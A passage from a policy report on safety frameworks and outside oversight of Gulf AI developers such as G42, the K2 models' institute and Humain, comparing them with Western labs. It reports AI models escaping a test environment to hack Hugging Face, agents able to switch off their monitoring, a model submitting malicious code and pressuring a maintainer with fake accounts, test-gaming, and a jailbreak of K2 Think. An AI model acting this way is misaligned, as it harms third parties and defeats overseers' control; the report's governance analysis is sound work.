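| 2 | Real-time monitoring, filtering of prompts, detection of unusual behaviour | Access controls and simulated attacks |
| 3 | Red-teaming and release in stages | Encryption, and access only with several people's approval |
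| 4 | "Maximum safety protocols" | "Maximum security measures" |

This summary gives little detail about the top level. The full framework, as METR quotes it, is more specific about security. At level 3, G42's protection must withstand concerted, state-supported attempts at theft. The definition of level 4 is nearly the same, so it is hard to see what protection G42 would add when a model moved up from level 3.

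All the security levels are about theft. None of the definitions METR quotes covers a request from G42's owners or the UAE government to hand over a model or remove its safeguards. This omission would be minor for most companies, but G42's chairman has held a senior security post, so such a request is one of the more likely ways for a dangerous model to leave the company's control.

Under its version of the strictest Seoul promise, G42 must restrict a model's use if it can't reach the deployment level that the model requires, and must stop developing the model's capabilities further if it can't reach the required security level.

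A Frontier AI Governance Board, a committee of G42's own staff, oversees the process and investigates failures to comply. The National (2025) reported that Andrew Jackson, the company's chief responsible AI officer, headed the board. In its press release, G42 (2025) also promised independent audits and public transparency measures. The company planned to introduce all this in three phases, with governance and basic security in the first six months, red-teaming and monitoring in the next six, and continuous improvement after that.

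The framework had apparently not changed by December 2025, when METR quoted the same definition of G42's thresholds as in its March edition. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had revised their policies in the meantime.

### Comparison with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

METR checked 12 frameworks for nine elements, including thresholds, protection of weights, conditions for stopping, and accountability. G42's framework is one of six that have all nine, along with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. METR recorded only whether each element was present and did not assess its quality.

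The table compares G42's framework with the 2025 versions of the three leading companies' policies. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| | G42 (February 2025) | Anthropic (version 2.2, May 2025) | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Google DeepMind (version 3.0, September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Biological, cyber | CBRN, automated AI research; cyber under investigation | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
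| Biological threshold | Enables a beginner to develop a weapon, or helps design a much worse one | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon | Gives novices meaningful help with known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Cyber threshold | Automates powerful attacks that could cause critical damage | None fixed yet | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits important flaws | Helps with major attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
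| First threshold for AI research | None | Can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | As useful as a very good mid-career engineer for every OpenAI researcher | Has substantially accelerated AI progress |
| Protection of weights | Four levels; the top two resist state-backed theft | Resists most attackers, but not novel attacks by states | Listed practices, such as access control and audits | Recommended levels from 2 to 4, depending on the capability |
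| Release of a dangerous model | Restricted until the required safeguards are in place | Requires evidence that safeguards resist persistent misuse | Only after safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | Only after managers approve a written safety case |

G42's threshold for biology is about as clear as the other developers'. Its threshold for cyberattacks is vaguer than OpenAI's, but G42 had one when Anthropic had not yet set its own.

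The largest gap concerns models that could speed up the development of more powerful AI. The three leading companies all watch for such models, but G42 does not list them as a hazard. With such a model, G42 could train stronger models faster than its safety staff could test them, and its policy would require action only when one of those models reached the biological or cyber threshold.

G42's framework also has no threshold for a model that deceives its developers or resists their control. Google DeepMind had begun to cover this risk in an exploratory way, and OpenAI listed several related abilities as subjects for research. Models of K2 Horizon's level already find unintended ways to pass tests, so this concern is no longer limited to the most advanced companies.

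Some of the table's entries for the leading companies are out of date. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is now at version 3.1, dated April. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a version that moved away from promises to pause unilaterally, according to Stelling and colleagues. On paper, G42 has therefore made a firmer promise to stop than Anthropic. The promise has constrained G42 little so far, because the company has had no model close enough to the frontier to test it.

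### How SaferAI graded the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded the 12 frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise scored higher than "may consider", and a mere mention scored 10%. They combined the criteria into four equally weighted areas.

G42 scored 24% overall, compared with a median of 18% and a low of 8% for Cohere. All the companies scored low, partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of experience. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

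The upper part of the table gives the overall scores and the four areas. The lower part gives some of the individual criteria.

| | G42 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall** | 24% | 34% | 33% | 20% |
| Identifying risks | 17% | 26% | 32% | 22% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 18% | 21% | 28% | 21% |
| Reducing risks | 24% | 41% | 38% | 27% |
| Governance | 38% | 49% | 35% | 12% |
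| *Selected criteria* | | | | |
| Risk committee of managers | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| External auditors | 90% | 75% | 50% | 10% |
| Staff can raise concerns | 90% | 90% | 25% | 0% |
| Risk committee of the board of directors | 0% | 25% | 90% | 0% |
| Halting development if safeguards fall short | 25% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Outsiders repeat the tests | 0% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Sharing test results | 25% | 90% | 75% | 50% |

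G42 ranks third because of its governance score. If only the other three areas were averaged, it would score about 20% and rank fifth, behind Google DeepMind and Meta, which would each score about 23%.

On governance, G42 scored well for management committees and audits but got no credit for board oversight or for naming a person responsible for each main risk. Its structure could catch mistakes by a careless engineer or an overconfident product team. It offers much less protection if the owners decide to go ahead despite a warning, which is the more important case for a company chaired by a member of the ruling family.

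SaferAI's help with the framework is a reason for caution about the ranking. An organisation that advises a company on what a good policy contains will probably find much of what it looks for when it grades that policy. Stelling and colleagues disclosed this connection and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check them. The help may also have improved the framework, but a grading by a group that had no part in writing it would be stronger evidence.

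The scores also cover only written promises, rather than what companies do. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. A company with a modest policy and careful staff could be safer than one with an impressive policy that managers ignore. Outsiders can compare Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies with long reports on tests of particular models, but they have less information to compare with G42's policy.

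### What G42 had done by October 2025

The best source on G42's practice is its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), published eight months after the framework. The report describes 23 initiatives, many already under way and the rest scheduled. G42 plans to update it every year.

By then, G42 had expanded the role of its Governance Board, which appears in the report as the Frontier AI Governance and Sensitive Use Case Committee. The board must approve frontier models and sensitive uses before G42 deploys them. A separate review committee evaluates products for all G42 companies and can stop a project in extreme cases. The policy should therefore cover Inception42, which makes G42's models, and the cloud company Core42.

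An executive council above them sets priorities and approves policies. It gets its authority from G42's chief executive and reports to the board on some matters. In October 2025 G42 described the council as "ready to actively engage", which suggests it had done little work yet. Everyone in this chain works for G42 or answers to its chief executive, so "independent" in the report means independent of the product team.

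G42 employees, partners and others can report concerns anonymously through a hotline run by an outside company. The hotline is a safeguard if people trust it and someone acts on the reports. G42 was still introducing its procedures for reporting AI incidents. A business leader who expects to break G42's general policy on responsible AI can ask in advance for an exception, sometimes for a fixed period. Large companies normally have such a process, but the public can't see how often G42 grants exceptions or for which models.

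SaferAI gave G42 one of its highest marks for promising external audits. G42 was still planning them when it wrote in the transparency report that "we will conduct annual external governance audits", and no results appear to be public. The easiest way for G42 to show that the committees work would be to publish an auditor's report, even a short one with the sensitive parts removed.

G42's documents also list different hazards. G42 wrote in its transparency report that its thresholds cover risks from biology, cybersecurity and autonomous decision-making, but its framework lists only biology and cybersecurity as hazards that G42 monitors. If G42 has added autonomous decision-making, it should publish the definition, because outsiders can't tell what kind of autonomy would count.

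### Does G42's policy cover the K2 models?

G42 helped launch the Institute's K2 Think model, but there is little sign that this brought the model under G42's safety policy. The launch included no public statement that G42's committees had reviewed the model or assigned it a safeguard level. According to its transparency report, G42's model inventory tracks the models that G42 itself is developing.

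G42 has rules that could apply when it offers K2 models to customers. It asks outside AI suppliers more than 40 questions on topics such as training data, bias testing and privacy. It can also set conditions on how other companies use its own models. K2 Horizon is available on G42's Compass platform, so G42 could have asked the Institute these questions, and it can monitor or refuse customers there. None of this gives G42 a say in how the Institute trains its next model or whether the Institute publishes the weights.

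The same engineers can therefore work under different rules on different projects. Zawya reported that Institute staff have contributed to Jais and to models for Hindi and Kazakh. G42's committees should review what they produce with G42's company on Jais, but no published framework applies to their work on K2, which is far more capable.

MBZUAI founded the Responsible AI Future Foundation with G42 and Microsoft, and G42 expects it to be one of the largest research institutes of its kind. The foundation does research and promotes good practice. It is separate from its founders, and G42's description of it includes no power to review their models.

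The simplest solution would be for the Institute to adopt G42's framework or a better one. It would then need to decide who could stop a release and on what evidence. Publishing a page on this would reveal few secrets, because the Institute already publishes so much about its training.

### Published safety tests of Gulf models

Gulf developers have published some results from refusal tests, which measure how often a model turns down a harmful request. None of them appears to have published a serious test of whether its best model could help someone make a biological weapon, which is the first hazard in G42's framework. That would take a dangerous-capability test, which measures how much a model could help someone who got past its refusals.

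The K2 Think paper has some of the most detailed results. Cheng and colleagues tested the model in four areas and gave each a score between 0 and 1:

| Area | Score |
|---|---|
| Keeping to safe behaviour over a long conversation | 0.89 |
| Refusing high-risk requests | 0.83 |
| Resisting attempts to get around its safeguards | 0.72 |
| Cybersecurity and protection of data | 0.56 |
| Average | 0.75 |

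The Institute deserves credit for publishing the weak result in the last area. Soon after K2 Think's release, the security company Adversa AI reported that it had got around the model's safeguards. The model showed users its reasoning, including parts of the rules it followed when refusing, and Adversa AI used this to adjust its requests until the model complied. Other developers' models have failed in similar ways, but the case shows that a refusal score is a poor measure of how well a model resists a determined attacker.

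TII left much of the safety work to its users. In the model card for Falcon 180B, it advised them to develop their own guardrails and assess the risks before using the model in a product. ALLaM's developers gave similar advice with their 7-billion-parameter preview, telling others to carry out thorough safety evaluations for their intended use. This advice is sensible for a bank building a chatbot, but it doesn't protect against the most serious risks, because a person who wants to misuse a model will not add guardrails to it.

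ALLaM 34B has also had a small outside test, the UI-level evaluation, in which other language models gave it 4.54 out of 5 on safety. The test used only 23 prompts, each run five times, to cover everything from dialects to arithmetic. A handful of safety prompts can show little more than that a chatbot behaves acceptably in basic cases. Because the humain-m3 preview's safety training was unfinished, tests of it would not show how the final model behaves.

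G42's first Jais model, from 2023, had several safeguards, including training on safe answers, filters for hateful language and a list of blocked keywords. These were reasonable for a model with 13 billion parameters. They mainly targeted offensive or inappropriate answers, the most likely problem with an Arabic chatbot at the time.

Anthropic's testing of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 is an example of a more demanding approach. According to METR, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, measured how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and tested it on LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about biological research. Each test covers a different step between knowing some biology and causing harm.

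The Institute could run LAB-Bench on K2 Horizon within days and at little cost. Trials with novices take longer, because the organisers need biologists to design realistic tasks and a comparison group with only ordinary internet access. But these trials are the most direct way to find out whether a model has reached the threshold G42 set in 2025.

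## Who can hold these developers to account

In the UAE and Saudi Arabia, nobody outside the state can force a developer to reveal what it is training or to stop. Western developers face prosecutors, outside evaluators, reporters and employees who resign in public, and each had some effect in 2026. But most could act only after something had gone wrong, or with the company's consent. American chip controls and Microsoft's agreement with G42 give foreigners some influence in the Gulf, but they are mainly meant to keep chips and technology away from China.

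### Law and courts after the Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, which seriously tested Western law. The models escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment, then used stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI itself announced the incident on 21 July.

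California's frontier AI law, SB 53, had been in force since January. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe. Yet the law didn't cover the hack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). As passed, it counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, had proposed a broader bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Wiener called the result a mistake.

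California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older laws. He announced a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued, calling OpenAI a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that endangers the community. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from risky practices. His complaint draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including an October report that agents inside the company could switch off their monitoring. OpenAI replied that every major AI company has the same problem and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the hack.

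Four days earlier, four non-profit groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI company, asking the court to stop all five from developing or deploying new models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). That is a much bigger demand than Bonta's, and a judge is less likely to grant it. Neither case appears to have produced a ruling by early December, so it is still unclear whether the courts can restrain these companies. But a prosecutor had taken one of the most powerful AI companies to court within four months of the company announcing the incident.

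The European Union got its enforcement powers on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's announcement. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to fix or withdraw one, and impose fines, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Brando Benifei, an MEP who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company's blog post.

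The EU's AI Office is small for the job. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). But it started quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models that pose systemic risks (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

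### Testers who need the company's consent

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. In July 2026 it ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. The institute reported in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that the model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. It said no harm had resulted. The institute and Anthropic both published what they learned. The test exposed a serious fault in a leading model, but it also showed that a government tester can create the kind of incident it is supposed to prevent.

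METR has had the deepest access of any independent evaluator. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without any human knowing. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from another research group spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*.

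METR has also disagreed with companies that gave it access. In May, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, it disagreed with Anthropic again, over whether the company's July models might have crossed an early-warning threshold.

The limits of this arrangement became clear the same month. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. A British House of Commons committee publicly asked Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. In a signed answer within a week, Pip White, who heads the company's British and Irish business, refused to provide the full report or the missing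 information (White, 2026). White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to check.

### Employees, reporters, investors and customers

Employees know the most about a developer's unreleased models. California's SB 53 lets certain employees sue if a company retaliates against them for reporting dangers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people the law protects. The final version mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who happens to find a problem may not be protected. The EU's AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with model developers.

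Some employees resigned and spoke openly instead. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. Coxon's departure drew much public attention to AI risk, but someone who has left a company can no longer see and report what it does next.

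Reporters turned these events into public arguments. Mission Local and the San Francisco Public Press, the small local outlets that published Pho's and Winshell's articles, both criticised a law that the state had presented as an achievement.

Investors can also obtain information from developers. In its amended share-sale filing of 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected of future models. Companies can be sued or penalized for misleading investors, so a filing is more credible than a blog post. Customers have had some effect too. Protests from researchers led Anthropic to disclose its hidden limits on Claude Fable 5.

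### The same channels in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

| Channel | Western developers in 2026 | UAE and Saudi developers |
|---|---|---|
| Binding law | EU and state laws; no comprehensive American federal law | No known law requiring safety tests of frontier models |
| Government testers | UK institute, by agreement | None known to have published tests of local models |
| Independent evaluators | METR and others, by agreement | Anyone can test open weights; no known access to internal models |
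| Courts | State and private lawsuits pending | Courts depend on the rulers; special commercial courts handle contract disputes |
| Press | Can investigate and publish | Local press restricted; foreign reporters work mostly from abroad |
| Whistleblowers | Partial protection | Some protection for reporting crimes, none known for reporting AI risks |
| Public resignations | Several, with wide publicity | None known over safety |
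| Shareholders | Large outside investors; public filings | State funds and royal chairs, with some foreign minority investors |
| Customers | Many, and able to switch | The largest are often governments and state companies |

Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, classed both the UAE and Saudi Arabia as "Not Free" in its 2025 report and found that neither has an independent judiciary. Reporters Without Borders placed both among the last 20 of 180 countries in its 2025 press freedom index. Many of the region's newspapers belong to people or groups close to the state. A company controlled by Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a brother of G42's chair, owns The National, and a Saudi media group with close ties to the government owns Arab News. Both papers report the developers' announcements in useful detail, but neither is likely to publish an embarrassing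 leaked safety report.

The most revealing reporting on the Gulf campuses has come from foreign news outlets. Four people told Reuters how the UAE was changing its data-centre plans after Iranian attacks, and Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal have reported on G42's ownership. This shows that people connected to the projects do talk to reporters, at least about money and buildings. Reporters would find it harder to get a leak about a dangerous model, because fewer people would know about it and the authorities could treat it as a national security matter.

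People who criticise the state take a serious risk. In 2018 a UAE court sentenced Ahmed Mansoor, the country's best-known human rights activist, to ten years in prison, largely for social media posts. Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi the same year, and American intelligence agencies concluded that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had approved an operation to capture or kill him. The crown prince denies ordering the killing. An AI researcher with a technical complaint is in a very different position from a dissident, but can't easily know in advance which complaints the government will regard as disloyal, and that uncertainty will keep many people quiet.

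Both countries have some whistleblower rules. Saudi Arabia adopted a law in 2024 to protect people who report crimes to the authorities. The Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone with its own courts and commercial law, introduced protections the same year for people who report financial crime or breaches of its rules. It is unclear whether these rules would protect a researcher who reports that a model can design a biological weapon, because the developer may not have broken any law by training it. Foreign researchers who lose their jobs can also lose their right to live in the country.

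Saudi Arabia and the UAE have no real counterpart to the independent groups that sued in San Francisco. In both countries, associations need the state's permission to operate, and neither government lets organisations campaign freely against its policies. There is also no elected parliament that could summon Humain's chief executive. The Saudi king appoints all members of the Shura Council, and the UAE's Federal National Council is mainly advisory.

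### When the chair is also the national security adviser or the crown prince

Sheikh Tahnoon chairs G42 while also holding government roles. In 2025, at the start of his official visit to Washington as national security adviser, the Abu Dhabi government, Microsoft and G42's cloud company announced a contract for a government cloud (Middle East AI News, *Abu Dhabi signs sovereign cloud deal with Microsoft and G42*). When Abu Dhabi created its council for AI policy, the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, in January 2024, it named Sheikh Tahnoon as chair and included G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, among the members. The council might otherwise have been a natural supervisor of G42.

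An employee's report to the security authorities could therefore end up with the chairman of the company it concerns. If someone leaked the report, the same authorities would investigate the leak. A national security adviser may himself want a dangerous model, for example to break into the networks of an enemy such as Iran, which attacked the UAE in 2026. He could order such work at G42 without an outside customer or a public contract.

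Saudi Arabia's crown prince, who chaired Humain at its launch, is also prime minister, so ministers who might regulate the company answer to him. The Saudi Data and AI Authority sets much of the kingdom's AI policy and also built the first ALLaM models. Its staff probably understand language models better than most regulators do, but they can hardly be neutral about a company that inherited their work.

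One advantage is that a foreign government worried about a Gulf model knows exactly whom to call, and that person can stop the project the same day. A promise from the US president, by contrast, may not bind Congress, the courts or the states.

### When EU rules reach a Gulf developer

The AI Act applies to developers outside Europe if they put a general-purpose model on the EU market. Offering paid access there clearly counts. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, publishing weights that Europeans can download generally counts too, if it is part of a commercial activity. The Institute of Foundation Models might argue that a university's free release is not commercial, but the fact that cloud companies sell access to K2 Horizon weakens that argument.

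A developer's obligations depend mainly on training compute. K2 Horizon is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Because the model is open, the Institute is exempt from some paperwork and doesn't need a representative in Europe, but it would still have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It has already published far more about its data than most companies have.

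A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP would lose these exemptions. Its developer would have to notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Commission can also apply these duties to a model trained with less compute if it is capable enough.

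Under the 2025 guidelines, a developer that adapts someone else's model generally becomes responsible for the new version if its own training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Arabic training of humain-m3 almost certainly fell below that threshold, but months of reinforcement learning on most of 35,000 GB300s could easily exceed it.

The Act would not reach a model that a Gulf developer trained and used only at home, for example for its own research. It also excludes models used exclusively for military or national security purposes. Outsiders would know least about the model in these cases. A developer could also avoid European inspectors by not releasing its best model in Europe, where American companies have sometimes withheld new products.

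Enforcement would be difficult even for a model on the European market. The Commission can fine a company in Abu Dhabi, but collecting the money is harder if the company has no property or customers in Europe. The Institute's Paris office gives the EU some leverage over the developer of the Gulf's strongest model. An order to withdraw open weights would not affect existing copies.

### When California's rules do

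SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or begun training, a model above California's compute threshold, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53*. No known Gulf model comes close, although 35,000 GB300s could train one that passes the threshold in about six weeks. The developer would also need enough connection to California for the state's courts to hear a case. The Institute has a laboratory there, but G42 or Humain might need to sell its model to Californians or open an office in the state.

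Under the law, only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a full safety framework. Humain could easily exceed that limit because the law counts the revenue of companies under common control, and the Public Investment Fund, which controls Humain, also controls many large businesses. The Gulf's most capable developer, a university institute, would probably fall below the limit and so could face the lightest duties.

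The penalties are small for a state-backed company. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.6% of the lowest cost estimate for a 90-day run on 35,000 chips. As a government body, TII could also claim immunity, because American law protects foreign states from many lawsuits, though usually not from those over their commercial activities in the United States. New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and these would raise similar questions about whether they reach foreign developers.

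For now, the EU can ask the Institute for documents about K2 Horizon, while California has nothing to enforce against any Gulf developer. Both would gain much more authority over a Gulf model close to the frontier if its developer released it in their markets.

### What foreign partners can see

Since local oversight is weak, American and European influence matters more. The table shows what each substitute could reveal about a dangerous model.

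| Substitute | What it can see | Model safety, or only chips and espionage? | Who could waive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export conditions | Number of chips, where they are and who uses them | Chips and espionage, as far as is public | US Commerce Department or the president |
| Microsoft's agreement with G42 | G42's compliance and its work with Microsoft | Both, though the safety terms are not public | Microsoft and G42, probably with both governments' consent |
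| American operators on site | Their own customers' use of the chips | Mostly security; safety only under their own policies | The operators |
| Share listing by Humain | Money, contracts, major risks | Safety only if it matters to investors | Saudi regulator, or a foreign one for a listing abroad |
| Foreign staff and offices | The training work itself | Both | Nobody directly, but managers can move the work elsewhere |

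#### American export conditions

The US Bureau of Industry and Security can find out a lot about chips. If it knows that 30,000 of them are in one building, it knows that a very large training run is possible, but not whether one is under way or how dangerous the resulting model is. No public condition requires G42 or Humain to tell the bureau either of these things.

The United States could add such a condition. Its best opportunity with G42 is before 6 April 2027, when the company's licence exemption is due to expire. After that, its leverage will depend on how much G42 still needs new chips, spare parts and support. The United States also has other interests in the UAE, including investment and help against Iran. In July 2026 it relaxed its controls without announcing any requirement on model safety.

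#### The Microsoft–G42 assurance agreement

When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, the two companies signed the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement is between the companies, which developed it in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Microsoft (2024) called it binding and said it covers trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity. It is the only known foreign arrangement with a Gulf developer that explicitly includes the safe development of AI.

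Five months later, the companies gave some details in Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024). Their joint compliance committee meets every quarter, and their teams review progress every week. G42 and its affiliates don't do business with anyone on the US government's combined list of restricted parties. G42 was adopting Microsoft's policies on responsible AI, which cover the design and use of applications, security during training, and red-teaming.

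This gives Microsoft a regular opportunity to ask G42 hard questions, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sits on G42's board. Microsoft would probably hear about a powerful new G42 model before any Western government did. The agreement's full text does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft could inspect a model that doesn't run on its cloud, or what penalty G42 would face for refusing an inspection.

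Microsoft also has reasons to avoid a confrontation. It owns part of G42, rents data centres from it and sells cloud services with it to the Abu Dhabi government. G42's chairman is also the national security adviser of the UAE, whose government is one of the two that oversee the agreement. The agreement doesn't bind TII, the Institute of Foundation Models or Humain.

#### American operators on site

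OpenAI and Oracle will know what runs on the chips they operate at Stargate UAE, but not what runs on G42's own chips in another building. If a Gulf developer rented chips from an American cloud company, that company could estimate the training compute from how many chips the developer used and for how long. It would not normally look at the model itself, because cloud customers expect confidentiality.

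In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers that train large AI models with potential for malicious use. It does not appear to have adopted the rule. A similar rule today could reveal within weeks that a foreign customer was training a frontier model on machines rented from an American cloud company, but it would not apply to chips that G42 or Humain operates itself.

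#### A share listing by Humain

If Humain goes ahead with its listing, the prospectus would probably show how much computing power it has promised to tenants, how much it spends on models, and what it pays to or receives from the state. These details would help outsiders judge whether Humain could train a frontier model.

A stock market listing would reveal less about a developer's safety than about its finances, because a company has to disclose only risks that could affect its share price and can usually describe them in general terms. Saudi Arabia's Capital Market Authority reports to the prime minister, who is the crown prince. A second listing in New York or London would bring an independent regulator and, in New York especially, investors who are quick to sue. Aramco, for example, sold 1.5% of its shares in Riyadh in 2019 and now publishes detailed accounts, but the state still decides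 its strategy.

#### Foreign staff and offices

Engineers in the Institute's Silicon Valley laboratory may know more about its next model than any inspector could learn in a week. They can resign, speak to reporters and find another job without leaving the country. Staff in Paris could use the EU's whistleblower channel. These employees' ability to speak out is the best existing safeguard for the K2 models, and it exists because the Institute had to go abroad to find researchers.

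This protection depends on where the Institute does its work. Managers could keep a sensitive project in Abu Dhabi and tell the foreign offices nothing. Staff with family or property in the UAE may also hesitate to speak, even from California. The protection is weaker at Humain if other companies build its models, because the people who know most about humain-m3 probably work for MiniMax in China.

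### Is Western oversight much better?

Defenders of the Gulf developers can fairly reply that Western oversight is also largely voluntary. METR and the British institute can't enter a company without permission. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful and then refused to show it to Parliament. President Trump has so far encouraged the companies to police themselves, and Congress has not regulated the technology, according to Swenson. The safety framework OpenAI had already published did not prevent the Hugging Face hack.

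They can add that a Gulf ruler could act faster than any Western legislature. Abu Dhabi could order G42, TII and the Institute to follow one strict safety framework tomorrow, with no lobbying, elections or lawsuits to delay it. Under pressure, G42 has already turned away quickly from its Chinese suppliers.

But G42 made that change because the United States could withhold chips and technology that it wanted. The case shows that the company can respond quickly to an outsider with leverage, but not that the UAE would impose a burdensome safety rule on itself. No outsider has yet used that leverage to demand such a rule. Western governments can also act quickly when they want to, as the American order on Claude Fable 5 showed.

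The more important difference is that Western channels can fail separately. Suppose a hidden danger could come to light through an evaluator, an employee, a prosecutor or a reporter, and each has only a 30% chance of exposing it. If the four are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

The figures are invented, and real channels are not fully independent, since reporters rely on employees and prosecutors rely on reporters. But if one person can close all four channels, having four is little better than having one. Neither Sheikh Tahnoon nor the crown prince would control every foreign journalist or engineer, but each has influence over most of the domestic channels.

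Voluntary access is also a stronger check when developers would face consequences for refusing it. If Anthropic shut METR out, journalists would write about it, some employees would object, and legislators would have a better argument for compulsory inspections. Humain has never given METR access, and hardly anyone has noticed. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as its partners in assessing frontier risks. It lists no Gulf developer, although it helped G42 write its framework.

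The Gulf states could correct this quickly by decree. The decree could give foreign evaluators standing access to any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, along with the right to publish their conclusions and to say what the developer had removed. Such a rule would impose almost no burden now, because no Gulf developer is known to have a model that it would delay. The evaluators would still need the state's permission to work there, but if the state withdrew their access, other governments would know that something had changed.
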